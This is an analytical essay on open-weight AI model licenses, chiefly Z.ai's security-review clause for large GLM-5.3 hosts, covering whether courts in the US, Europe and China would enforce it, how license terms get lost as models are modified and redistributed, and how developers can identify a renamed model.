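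The missing definition of "affiliates" matters more here than under a license with a low threshold. Few hosts have revenue above $10 billion on their own, but a small host could exceed that threshold if a very large investor with a minority stake counts as an affiliate. The Chinese text uses a legally defined term, so it may be clearer than the English text on whether such an investor counts.

### Who has to pass it

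Z.ai's definition of Model as a Service closely resembles the one in the Kimi K3 license and, according to noze, has the same two exclusions, for embedded features and relayed requests. The definition therefore leaves out most large deployers. A carmaker with $150 billion in revenue and no hosting business can build GLM-5.3 into its cars, or let 100,000 employees use it to write software, without contacting Z.ai. If the same carmaker owned a cloud company, it would have to pass the review first, just as a supermarket chain with a hosting subsidiary needs an agreement for Kimi K3.

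The argument for the review is stronger for hosting itself. GLM-5.3 is hard to run privately because it needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, which is far beyond an ordinary laptop. Many people who want to use the model, including some attackers, will therefore need a host, which can see their requests. But attackers can choose a host that needs no review. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers GLM-5.3 on its own machines. Its annual revenue is well below $10 billion, so it needs no review unless it has a much larger affiliate. Smaller, less well-known hosts don't need one either, under the same condition.

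A very large company can also sell access to the model through a smaller one. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.3*, a page in its AI model catalogue, offers GLM-5.3 to customers of its Foundry service. The model runs on the infrastructure of Fireworks AI, a specialist host, and Microsoft warns that customers' data leaves its systems. The exclusion for passing on requests does not fully settle whether the clause applies to Microsoft, because the company also hosts other models itself and the clause covers anyone with such a business. But Microsoft could argue that it is not using GLM-5.3, since Fireworks runs it. If that is right, Foundry customers can buy access to GLM-5.3 without any review by Z.ai, provided that Fireworks and its affiliates are below the threshold.

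The security review clause also applies to only one of the two models in the GLM-5.3 family, the larger GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT license, which *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (Laurent, 2026) describes as the unmodified standard text. Flash had more downloads by September 2, when noze counted 441,348 for Flash and 94,403 for GLM-5.3.

The two models have similar general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 and Flash at 57 on its Intelligence Index. Flash may be much weaker at hacking, which could justify its looser license, but the index does not measure hacking ability. A host can avoid the review by offering Flash, which costs about a ninth as much as GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own service.

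Z.ai might not keep the clause in later licenses, since it wrote this one specifically for GLM-5.3. It announced a successor, GLM-5.4, on November 23. It again planned to publish the weights only after a safety check, according to the Korean news article *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (Song, 2026). Z.ai can do that check alone, whereas a review of hosts requires the hosts to take part.

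### Has anyone passed the review?

No host appears to have announced that it has passed, and Z.ai does not appear to have published a result. Amazon is the clearest test case because its revenue is far above $10 billion and its Bedrock service fits the definition of Model as a Service. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock on October 6, 2026. It shares revenue with Z.ai based on customer usage of the model, according to *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网.

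TMTPost's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*, a short news item from the same day, reports that Z.ai has similar agreements with several other cloud companies outside China and with Alibaba Cloud. Huawei's cloud business already offered GLM-5.3 and had agreed in principle to a similar deal. Neither report mentions a security review.

Amazon may have passed the review in private. Its contract with Z.ai may also have replaced the public license, since a developer can give one customer different terms. In that case, the contract could contain stricter safety duties than the license, or none. Huawei's position is harder to explain because it offered the model before completing its revenue deal. Unless Z.ai had given Huawei other permission, the public license applied and the review should have taken place before Huawei offered the model.

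So the public can see that money changes hands, but it cannot see whether Z.ai has inspected anything.

### Which duties grow with size, and which can anyone measure?

Ideally, a safety duty aimed at large companies would require more of a company as more people depend on it, and would produce evidence that outsiders could check. The terms above do poorly on at least one of these criteria.

| Term | Does it grow with the company's size? | Can anyone measure compliance? |
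| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3's banned uses | No | Rarely: a breach may become public, but obeying the ban leaves no evidence |
| Bans on automated posting in the StarCoder 2 and BLOOM licenses | No | Partly: posts are public, but the model behind them may be unknown |
| Disclosure rules in most of the policies Klyman studied | No | Partly: labels are visible, but unlabeled machine text is hard to identify |
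| Guardrail advice on MPT-30B's model card | No | An outsider could test the guardrails, but the advice is not binding |
| Security review for GLM-5.3 | Yes, in one step at $10 billion | By Z.ai, at the time of the review; by others only if someone publishes the result |

The bans expose large companies to more risk, because a host with millions of customers has far more opportunities to "allow" a forbidden use than a start-up does, and more to lose in a dispute. But M3's license does not require a large host to do more than a start-up to prevent forbidden uses.

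GLM-5.3's review depends on size, but only crudely. A group with $9 billion in revenue has no duty, while one with $11 billion has the same duty as one with $500 billion. Z.ai decides the review's scope, so it could ask more of the largest hosts, but the clause doesn't require it to. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many people use the model through a particular host.

For the review to reveal much about a host's safeguards, Z.ai would have to inspect a company many times its own size and be willing to reject it.

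## Would a court enforce the terms?

No court appears to have ruled on whether an open-weight license binds a company that broke it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use term, even where users had clearly broken one. There is no known ruling on a model license from 2025 or 2026 either. For now, the best guides are older cases about model trains, video games and telephone listings.

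A hypothetical dispute shows how those cases might apply. An American cloud company with $40 billion in annual revenue downloads GLM-5.3's weights from a mirror, a copy posted online by someone other than Z.ai. The company sells access to the model but refuses the security review that Z.ai's license requires of hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue. Z.ai sues in a US federal court.

Z.ai could bring two claims. To win on copyright infringement, it must own a copyright in something the host copied, and the review requirement must limit the license's permission to copy. To win on breach of contract, it must show that the host agreed to the license and that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim. For either claim, it also needs a remedy that would matter to a company of that size.

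### Does anyone own the weights?

US copyright protects original works by human authors. Under its 2023 guidance on AI, the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. A human must have exercised "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compares someone who types a prompt to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image that a computer scientist said his machine had made alone.

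Henderson and Lemley, who teach at Princeton and Stanford, think weights probably fail the same test. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated, partly random process sets the billions of numbers, and nobody decides what any one of them should be. Henderson and Lemley consider the developer's choices as remote from the weights as a prompt is from the picture it produces, or perhaps more remote.

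A second objection to copyright in weights is that US copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as an appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). But object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such human-written original.

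The developer's best reply on authorship is to compare training to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the light, even though a camera made the image. A developer's staff may likewise write sample answers, rank the model's responses and choose its manner. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can steer a model toward, for example, a political viewpoint, and can even edit some specific behaviors, but they regard most of this as high-level guidance. A photographer also knows roughly what the picture will show. The host's lawyers would certainly quote Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3's ability to exploit software flaws had developed faster than the company expected. The comparison would work better for a small model trained on examples that its developer wrote by hand.

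A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a version of its training data. Under *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a collection of facts can be copyrighted only if someone selected or arranged them with a little creativity, and an ordinary telephone directory does not qualify. Most developers scrape other people's text and filter it automatically, so their collections may not qualify either. Even if a collection did, the weights would have to be substantially similar to it, which they rarely are. A developer could point to passages of its own writing that the model has memorized, but that argument would be awkward for an AI company because authors and publishers use it to claim that models infringe their copyrights.

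The code that comes with the weights is a more promising basis for a claim. According to noze, Z.ai's license uses the word "Software" to cover the weights, configuration files, and inference and training code. People write code, so a host that copies the whole folder has probably copied something Z.ai owns. Henderson and Lemley agree that this argument is plausible but think it has little practical value, since other programs can run the same weights. For example, noze found that GLM-5.3's model card lists seven ways to run the model, including the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. The host could delete Z.ai's code and keep using the weights, and it could do without the documentation even more easily.

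Z.ai therefore probably has a copyright in its code but not in the weights. Earlier defendants who won by arguing that software was functional had generally copied only part of a program, such as its interface. The host copied every number in the weights, so a judge might hesitate to rule that anyone may copy them.

### Did the host agree to anything?

A contract can bind a company even if nobody owns the weights, but only if the company agreed to it. US courts normally treat a click on "I accept" as agreement. If there is no click, they usually ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms. Henderson and Lemley call this a low bar and note that Meta and Stability AI meet it by requiring a click before downloads from their official pages.

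| How the company got the weights | Did it agree? |
| --- | --- |
| Clicked to accept the license | Almost certainly, unless the employee who clicked had no authority to bind the company |
| Downloaded from a gated page, which requires an account and acceptance | Almost certainly, and the developer has a record of who accepted and when |
| Downloaded from an open page with a license file beside the weights | Possibly, if the notice was prominent |
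| Copied from a mirror that kept the license file | Doubtful |
| Copied from a mirror that removed the license file | Almost certainly not, unless it knew the terms from elsewhere |

Some developers try to avoid the problem by wording their licenses differently. One of MiniMax's model licenses takes effect on acceptance "or access to" the model. That wording cannot create an agreement by itself, because a court would still ask whether the company had seen it.

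Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly repost models with the license changed or missing, and they found a third-party site that offered Stable Diffusion without any terms on the page. A company that copies a model from such a site has dealt only with the site's operator. *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) shows why this matters. Meta sued a firm for collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram, and lost because the firm could do so without logging in, and so without using an account covered by Meta's terms.

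The imaginary host refused to take part in the review, so it knows about it. That makes it less innocent than someone who finds an unlabeled file. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an appeals court held Verio to terms it had never clicked to accept. Verio had looked up customer data in Register.com's database daily and had seen the terms each time.

But Verio kept returning to Register.com's own computers, while the host took nothing directly from Z.ai. If nobody owns the weights, the host doesn't need Z.ai's permission to use them, so using them doesn't show that it accepted Z.ai's offer. The host can say that it read the offer and rejected it.

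Z.ai's lawyers would therefore look for an earlier download. If one of the host's engineers had tested GLM-5.3 from the official page, Z.ai could argue that the host had agreed to the terms before it visited the mirror. The lawyers would also ask for the host's internal reviews. Cooley advises companies to investigate the licensing history of weights that come through an intermediary. This is sensible, but a company that does it will find it harder to deny that it knew the terms.

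Unlike a contract, a copyright binds people who never agreed to anything, so if Z.ai held a copyright in the weights, the host would need permission no matter where it got them.

### Is the review a condition or a promise?

Even if the court finds that Z.ai owns something the host copied, the host may have a license to copy it. The court would then have to decide whether the review requirement is a *condition*, which limits the permission to copy, or a *covenant*, which is a promise the host makes under the license. A host that copies in breach of a condition can be liable for copyright infringement. If the requirement is a covenant, the host is liable only for breach of contract, and the court must again ask whether it agreed to the terms.

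*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading case for developers. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. The license let anyone copy and modify the files "provided that" they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing either. The trial judge thought this could only be a breach of contract. The appeals court disagreed, holding that "provided that" created conditions, and that Jacobsen had a real economic interest in them even though he charged nothing.

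*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limits when breaking a license term infringes copyright. MDY sold Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft while the user was away. Blizzard, which makes the game, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who used them were infringing its copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ban was a covenant, meaning a contractual promise, rather than a condition of the copyright license. Breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behavior it disliked into infringement by making the license conditional on avoiding it. Glider's users had broken the rules without copying or altering the game in a way the license did not allow.

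Most acceptable-use clauses look like Blizzard's ban. MiniMax's rule against military use restricts what people do with the model once they have it, so a court that followed *MDY* would probably treat the rule as a covenant, whatever the license called it.

Z.ai's clause has a better chance. As Brand and Lambert quote it, a large host "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software" commercially. The word "before" suggests a condition. A host also has to copy the weights onto its servers and load them into memory to use them, so Z.ai can argue that the clause controls whether the host may copy, not how it behaves afterward. The host would answer that a security review has no more to do with copying than a ban on bots does.

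Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 has the same structure as Z.ai's, except that the licensee must sign a separate agreement instead of passing a review. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit suggested in a footnote that someone who keeps using a work without making the required payments may infringe, even though payment is unrelated to copying, because payment is central to every commercial license. Moonshot could try to use this exception because its agreements share revenue, but Z.ai could not, because its review is not a payment. Z.ai might therefore be limited to a breach of contract claim over its safety review where Moonshot could sue for infringement, even though the wording of the two licenses is nearly identical.

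Better drafting would make the terms easier to enforce. Mistral's license for Devstral 2 grants no rights to companies above its revenue limit, which leaves little to argue about. Z.ai could similarly grant large hosts no commercial rights until they pass.

### Does copyright law displace the contract?

Even if Z.ai proves an agreement, the host can argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract claim, a defense called preemption. Contract law is mostly state law, and Congress has barred the states from creating their own equivalents of copyright. To decide whether a state-law claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement.

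Developers favor *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, charging businesses more than consumers. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online, although the license inside the box forbade commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighboring states, enforced the license. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, restrains only the people who agree to it, so the agreement itself was the extra element. On that view, federal law would hardly ever displace a contract.

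Other courts have moved away from this position. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying transcriptions taken from its pages. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, threw out the claim because Genius, which didn't own the songs, was trying to control copying, and only copyright law can do that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Henderson and Lemley place the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, on this side of the split. The Ninth matters most here because Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters there.

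The court in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) reached a similar result using a different test. X, the social network, sued a company that collected public posts and sold the data. Judge William Alsup, a trial judge in California, asked whether X's terms would obstruct what Congress meant copyright law to achieve, rather than whether X's claims had an extra element. He found that they would, for three reasons. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive license to their posts, yet it wanted to exclude everyone else from them. Its terms would have overridden fair use, which lets people copy without permission for some purposes. They would also have given X control over things that copyright doesn't protect, such as user names and counts of likes.

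Copyright law can generally displace a state-law claim even over material it doesn't protect. Congress left facts, ideas and methods free on purpose, so most courts do not let a state restore private control over them. Z.ai could therefore lose its copyright claim because the weights are unprotected, and then lose its contract claim because copyright law bars states from restoring that protection.

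Courts are more likely to enforce safety terms than most other terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst, since these come closest to a private copyright. A promise to pay usually survives the extra-element test, and Henderson and Lemley think specific safety terms with little connection to copying might too. For example, a ban on writing malicious code protects the public from attacks, which a court could see as different in kind from controlling copies.

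The security review falls somewhere in between. Its stated purpose is safety, but it forbids commercial use until Z.ai consents, and a copyright owner has the same power to withhold consent. A judge in Chicago who followed *ProCD* would probably let the claim proceed. A judge who followed *X Corp.* would ask whether Z.ai was protecting the public or its sales, since Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3 itself. In *X Corp.*, the company's wish to be paid for the data counted against it.

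Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. A separate agreement, such as the one Amazon may have with Z.ai, is the negotiated kind. Amazon would have signed it, so its consent would be clear, and the agreement could set out the review in detail. A safety duty would be much more likely to be enforceable there than in the public license, although outsiders could not read it. MiniMax chose Singapore law for one of its licenses. Congress displaced rights under *state* law, and it isn't obvious how a US court would apply that rule to a contract under foreign law.

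Other US laws offer Z.ai little help. Trade secret law does not protect something its owner has published. The federal computer-hacking statute punishes people who enter systems without permission, but since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) it has not covered people who misuse information they were allowed to access. The law against breaking digital locks does not help either, because an open download has no lock.

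### What would the judge order?

Even if Z.ai overcomes all of this and proves a breach of contract, the usual remedy is damages, a sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Z.ai's measurable loss is zero, because the clause sets no fee for the review and Z.ai would have earned nothing if the host had taken it and passed.

Z.ai could argue that the host would have failed and that some of the host's customers would then have bought from Z.ai. But the clause sets no standard for passing, so it is hard to prove that anyone would have failed. Even if Z.ai succeeded, the award would compensate it for lost sales, regardless of the danger.

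If a criminal used the host's unfiltered service to break into a hospital's network, the loss would fall on the hospital, which has no contract with either company. Z.ai could claim that the attack had damaged its reputation, but it would have to show that a review would have led to a filter, that the filter would have stopped the attack, and that the publicity cost it a definite amount of money.

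A license can avoid this problem by setting the damages in advance, and courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm. The standard MIT license, which Z.ai's text follows closely, has no such clause and no termination clause. MiniMax's license allows MiniMax to terminate after any breach, and the licensee must then delete the model. That gives MiniMax a clear demand to make, but if the licensee refused, MiniMax would again have to go to court.

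Copyright damages can be larger because the owner can claim the infringer's profits. But if Z.ai owns only some replaceable code, little of the host's profit comes from that code. US law also allows fixed damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement if the owner registered the work in time, but the host earns that much in about two minutes.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, would matter far more. The judge could forbid the host from selling access to GLM-5.3 until it passed the review. Nobody would need to put a price on the missing safeguards, and the host would lose the whole service rather than a small fee. A judge would probably be more willing to order the host to stop selling access than to order a review with no stated standard, because that review could lead to continuing disputes about what each side owed the other.

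Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a winning plaintiff cannot count on getting an injunction, even in an intellectual property case. It must show that it would suffer irreparable harm and that money would be inadequate. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The difficulty of measuring Z.ai's loss helps show that money would be inadequate, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai has suffered any harm. Jacobsen had this problem when his case returned to the trial judge in 2009 after his victory on appeal. He again asked for a preliminary injunction and lost because he had not produced evidence of actual or imminent harm.

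Z.ai's position would be worse in one respect, because it has published the weights for anyone to download and hosts below $10 billion can sell the model without any review. The host would argue that one more service could not do irreparable harm. Z.ai's best answer is that a very large host could give many more people access to the model's hacking ability. It would need evidence, such as records of attacks made through the host's service.

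The host would also accuse Z.ai of using security as a pretext to keep out a competitor. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner's license had barred customers from building competing products for 99 years. A review is far less extreme than that ban, but Z.ai would find it easier to defend if it had published a standard, answered applicants promptly and approved some of its rivals.

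On these facts, Z.ai would probably lose. Its claim would be much stronger if the host had clicked to accept the license, or if Z.ai could sue where courts follow *ProCD*. The problem with remedies would remain in either case.

### Would Europe or China be different?

European contract law is more favorable to developers. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade it. The EU's top court held that when neither copyright nor the special EU right in databases protects a collection of data, EU database law does not stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Genius*. National law can still limit such terms, and a host that used a mirror could still argue that it never agreed to any terms.

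Ownership is as uncertain in Europe as in the US. EU copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which again suggests that human choices are needed. The database right protects investment rather than creativity, so it seems more promising for a company that has spent millions on training. But a database must consist of independent items that people can retrieve separately, and a single weight means nothing by itself. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could try to claim it but Z.ai and Moonshot could not.

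Recent European rulings on AI and copyright concern what songwriters and photographers can demand from developers, and don't give a developer any rights of its own in the weights. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for reproducing song lyrics, while the High Court in London decided that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' pictures. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the Munich court went further in July 2026, holding that songs memorized in models on German servers are infringing reproductions.

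The closest ruling to the imaginary dispute comes from China. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its own app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment in Douyin's favor, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports. The court found the two models' structure and parameters highly similar, and Yiruike had no convincing evidence that it had developed its own model. The court ruled under unfair competition law and held that copyright law did not protect the model.

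The decision has influence beyond Beijing because China's Supreme People's Court included it in a September 2025 list of typical cases, which it publishes so that courts apply the law consistently, as China IP Law Update (2025) explains in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Douyin only had to show that it had invested heavily in the model, that a rival had used the model without permission, and that the rival was competing for the same users. It did not have to show a human author or a contract.

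Z.ai could make a similar argument against a host with business in China, even one that used a mirror. The host would reply that Z.ai, unlike Douyin, released its model to the public. The court would then have to decide whether ignoring one condition of a free license violates business ethics, which no reported ruling has decided. The law would also protect Z.ai as a competitor. Douyin won because Yiruike was drawing away its users, but a bank that skipped a safety duty while using a model internally would not draw away anyone's users.

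## Do the duties follow the weights, and can the developer check them?

The imaginary host in that lawsuit sold GLM-5.3 under the model's real name, so Z.ai knew whom to sue. Developers often know less about who is deploying their model, because several strangers may have compressed, retrained, renamed and republished it before it reaches a deployer. Each of them should pass the license terms on with the weights (lawyers call this *flow-down*), but any of them can drop the terms, deliberately or by accident.

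### How the terms get lost

One of MiniMax's model licenses has one of the more demanding flow-down clauses. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement, keep a notice file in every copy and display "Built with MiniMax AI". If they also distribute another model that they made or improved using MiniMax's, its name must begin with "MiniMax". Moonshot AI requires much less. As in the MIT license, its notices must appear in "all copies or substantial portions" of Kimi K3.

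A typical chain starts with a volunteer who quantizes the model, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The volunteer uploads the result to a new page on Hugging Face. The uploader writes the line that sets the page's license label, and the page has a license file only if the uploader adds one. Z.ai's model page for GLM-5.3 already lists 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones, and the license terms could have been left out of any of the 40.

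Someone who fine-tunes the volunteer's copy on medical questions may regard the result as their own work and pick a new license for it. They may also publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that users combine with the original model. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so Moonshot's rule about copies may not apply to it.

A third person merges the medical model with another one, for instance by averaging their weights. The merged model is then subject to both licenses, and it can be impossible to comply with both. If each developer's license required the merged model's name to start with that developer's name, no name would satisfy both.

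Finally, a host downloads the merged model and sells access to it. Its customers get answers without downloading the model, so there is no download to carry the license file. By this point, a deployer may not know who trained the original model.

None of these steps cancels the original terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata*, a study of missing model records, treats it as a violation when a model is derived from one under a Responsible AI License but its own license omits the restrictions. But a missing notice weakens the developer's contract claim.

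### What the studies found

Many models have license terms that ought to stay with the weights as they are passed on. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) combined interviews with a count of public repositories. They estimated that about 40,000 repositories had adopted licenses with behavioral-use clauses, another name for acceptable-use clauses, by the end of 2023. Their 2025 follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a license, and 12.1% of those, or nearly 80,000, had behavioral clauses. The group also put a license generator online, which people used to write 308 licenses in 14 months. All 25 clauses it offers are restrictions on use.

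These counts measure adoption but not compliance, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance with such licenses "severely lacking". Software that scans code can find a licensed model, but it may not reveal how people use it.

Licenses often change when someone modifies a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to link modified models to their parents. The license differed in 14.98% of 320,065 such pairs, and most changes went from restrictive to permissive. Google's older Gemma license required distributors to give "all third party recipients" a copy of the agreement, but when a model derived from Gemma changed license, it most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have none of Gemma's use restrictions.

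A license change is not always a breach, and about 85% of the pairs kept the same license. The Gemma problem is also fading, since Google has moved to Apache 2.0. But the safety advice in model cards can also get lost. Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

More terms seem to disappear when a model is built into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python programs that load, rather than just mention, any of 9,112 popular models, then compared the licenses. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% conflicted with the model's license. Projects kept licenses written specially for AI models, which often restrict use, in only 0.4% of cases.

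The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. It falls to 3.2% under a set of rules from the European Union and to 1.1% under those of an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably answer that the older rules overlook the special terms of AI licenses. But a GitHub project seldom contains a model's weights. Its code usually downloads them from Hugging Face, so an MIT license on that code does not necessarily cover the model.

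Even the short notice that permissive licenses require often goes missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labeled with MIT or similar licenses lacked the license text. When a model did have a complete notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. This is a bad sign for Moonshot and Z.ai, which both put their extra conditions inside an MIT-style license, because a company that treats the file as routine paperwork may never read them.

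Telling developers about license conflicts has had a modest effect. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced the models and datasets behind 12,180 GitHub projects and found at least one license conflict in 52% of these supply chains. Their broad definition of a conflict includes missing licenses and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts, of which developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight when the study appeared.

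All of these studies used public repositories, which include the work of many hobbyists and researchers. Large companies have lawyers and may do better, but outsiders cannot search their private code.

Some terms are missing from the start. Chae and colleagues found that 15% of the 500 most-downloaded models had no explicit license. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the licenses nor the model cards mention it. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable license data, digital signatures on model cards, and platform tools that copy this information to every modified version. Such tools could fix much of the paperwork on Hugging Face, but a host would still have to show the terms to its customers.

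### What a host's customer agrees to

A deployer that only calls a host's service agrees to whatever terms the host puts in the contract. The technology lawyer Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, describes this as a problem of information design. The license is still on the model's page, but the customer has to find out which model it is using and then look up the license.

On Amazon's Bedrock, using a model counts as agreeing to its terms. The AWS customer agreement takes effect when a customer clicks "I Accept" or first uses any service, whichever comes earlier. A separate page, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, adds terms for individual models. Some developers, including Anthropic and AI21 Labs, sell their models on Bedrock themselves, and customers accept the developer's own agreement. AWS sells the Qwen models itself and links to their licenses on Hugging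 Face. Five of the six links lead to a license file, and the sixth leads only to the model's general page.

The seller's identity matters because, if a customer broke a Qwen license, AWS could treat it as a breach of its own contract with the customer. Alibaba would first have to show that the link had also created an agreement between the customer and Alibaba.

Bedrock customers used to have to enable each model manually, which gave someone an occasion to read the terms. AWS removed that step in October 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Customers can still read the agreements in the model catalog, as AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains, but only Anthropic's models still require a form before first use. A large company can submit that form once for all its accounts, so most of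 its engineers may never see it.

Amazon's other main AI service, SageMaker, is stricter. For models that need a license agreement, the customer must declare acceptance in the code that launches the model, according to AWS's *Model sources and license agreements*. This leaves better evidence of acceptance than use alone. But the sample code on that page already declares acceptance, so an engineer who copies it can accept the license without opening it.

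Other companies handle the terms differently. Databricks writes some restrictions on Kimi models into its own contract. The AI platform Oxen.ai's *AI Policy* links to the licenses of individual models and, for Meta's Llama models, to the list of banned uses. The business software company Hyland builds on Bedrock, and its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) refers customers to AWS's page of model terms. To read a Qwen license, a Hyland customer would have to follow one link to AWS and another to Hugging Face.

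Yuskeselieva wrote in March 2026 that she knew of no major host that tells customers about the original model's license as a standard part of its service. AWS's legal page is at least a partial exception. She proposes making hosts disclose the model's identity, its license and any credit the license requires. Deployers would then know which terms exist but would still have to decide whether those terms bind them.

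Moonshot doesn't need most of this, because its separate agreement is mainly for hosts. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed the $20 million limit. Moonshot therefore has to find only a fairly small number of companies, as long as they disclose which model they are selling.

### Ways to identify a model

If a host sold Kimi K3 under another name, Moonshot could look for several kinds of evidence. The easiest to find is a leaked model name. For example, an outside developer spotted a reference to Kimi K2.5 in the technical responses of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. The host can remove such a name once it notices. Asking the model its name works less well, because a model trained on another model's answers may give the other model's name.

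The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is harder to hide. Different model families cut the same text differently, so an investigator can send a service unusual words, code and several languages, and note how many tokens it charges for each. If the counts match Kimi K3's published tokenizer across hundreds of samples, the match is unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't prove that the service runs Kimi K3, because successive versions of a model often share a tokenizer and any developer can use a published one.

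Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model before release to identify the weights themselves. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget chosen pieces of information, so that the developer can later look for the same gaps in a suspect model. The method correctly verified every fingerprinted model in the paper's tests. It cannot help with a model already released without a fingerprint.

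Other fingerprints use patterns that ordinary training leaves in a model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) compares a model's internal activity when it reads harmful and harmless requests. The difference is distinctive for each model family. The fingerprint identified the right family for all 76 modified models tested and held up well against fine-tuning, merging and quantizing. A modification designed to remove refusals would be a harder test, because it targets the behavior the fingerprint relies on. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares activity patterns across a wider range of inputs and finds that they stay similar in related models, even when the models differ in size.

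Both methods require access to the suspect model's internal activity. Z.ai could use them on a renamed copy on Hugging Face, but not on a model inside Amazon's data centers unless Amazon cooperated. Without that cooperation, Z.ai would need a test that uses only the service's answers. Yuskeselieva cites one that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena presented in 2025, with a precision of 90 to 95% on benchmarks covering more than 600 models. At that precision, five to ten of every hundred models the test flagged would be unrelated to the developer's. The share would be higher if few of the suspected services were using the model. A positive result is enough to justify a letter to the host, but probably not to win a lawsuit without other evidence.

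McDuff and colleagues also suggest watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output. The program that runs the model usually adds the watermark as it picks each word. With open weights, the host controls that program and can switch the watermark off.

An audit of token counts instead checks how much the host has sold, which a developer needs to know when it is owed a share of revenue. The auditor compares the host's usage records with its bills and payments. The host must consent to this, normally in the separate agreement.

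| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked model name | The service referred to the model on that day | Whether it still uses the model |
| Matching tokenizer | The service probably uses a model with that tokenizer | Which version, and who trained it |
| Fingerprint in the weights | This copy derives from the developer's model | Who is running other copies |
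| Fingerprint in the answers | The service probably runs a related model | Whether this is one of the false alarms |
| Watermark in the output | A marked model probably produced this text | Who ran the model; a missing mark proves nothing |
| Audit of token counts | How much the host sold, if its records are honest | What customers used the model for |

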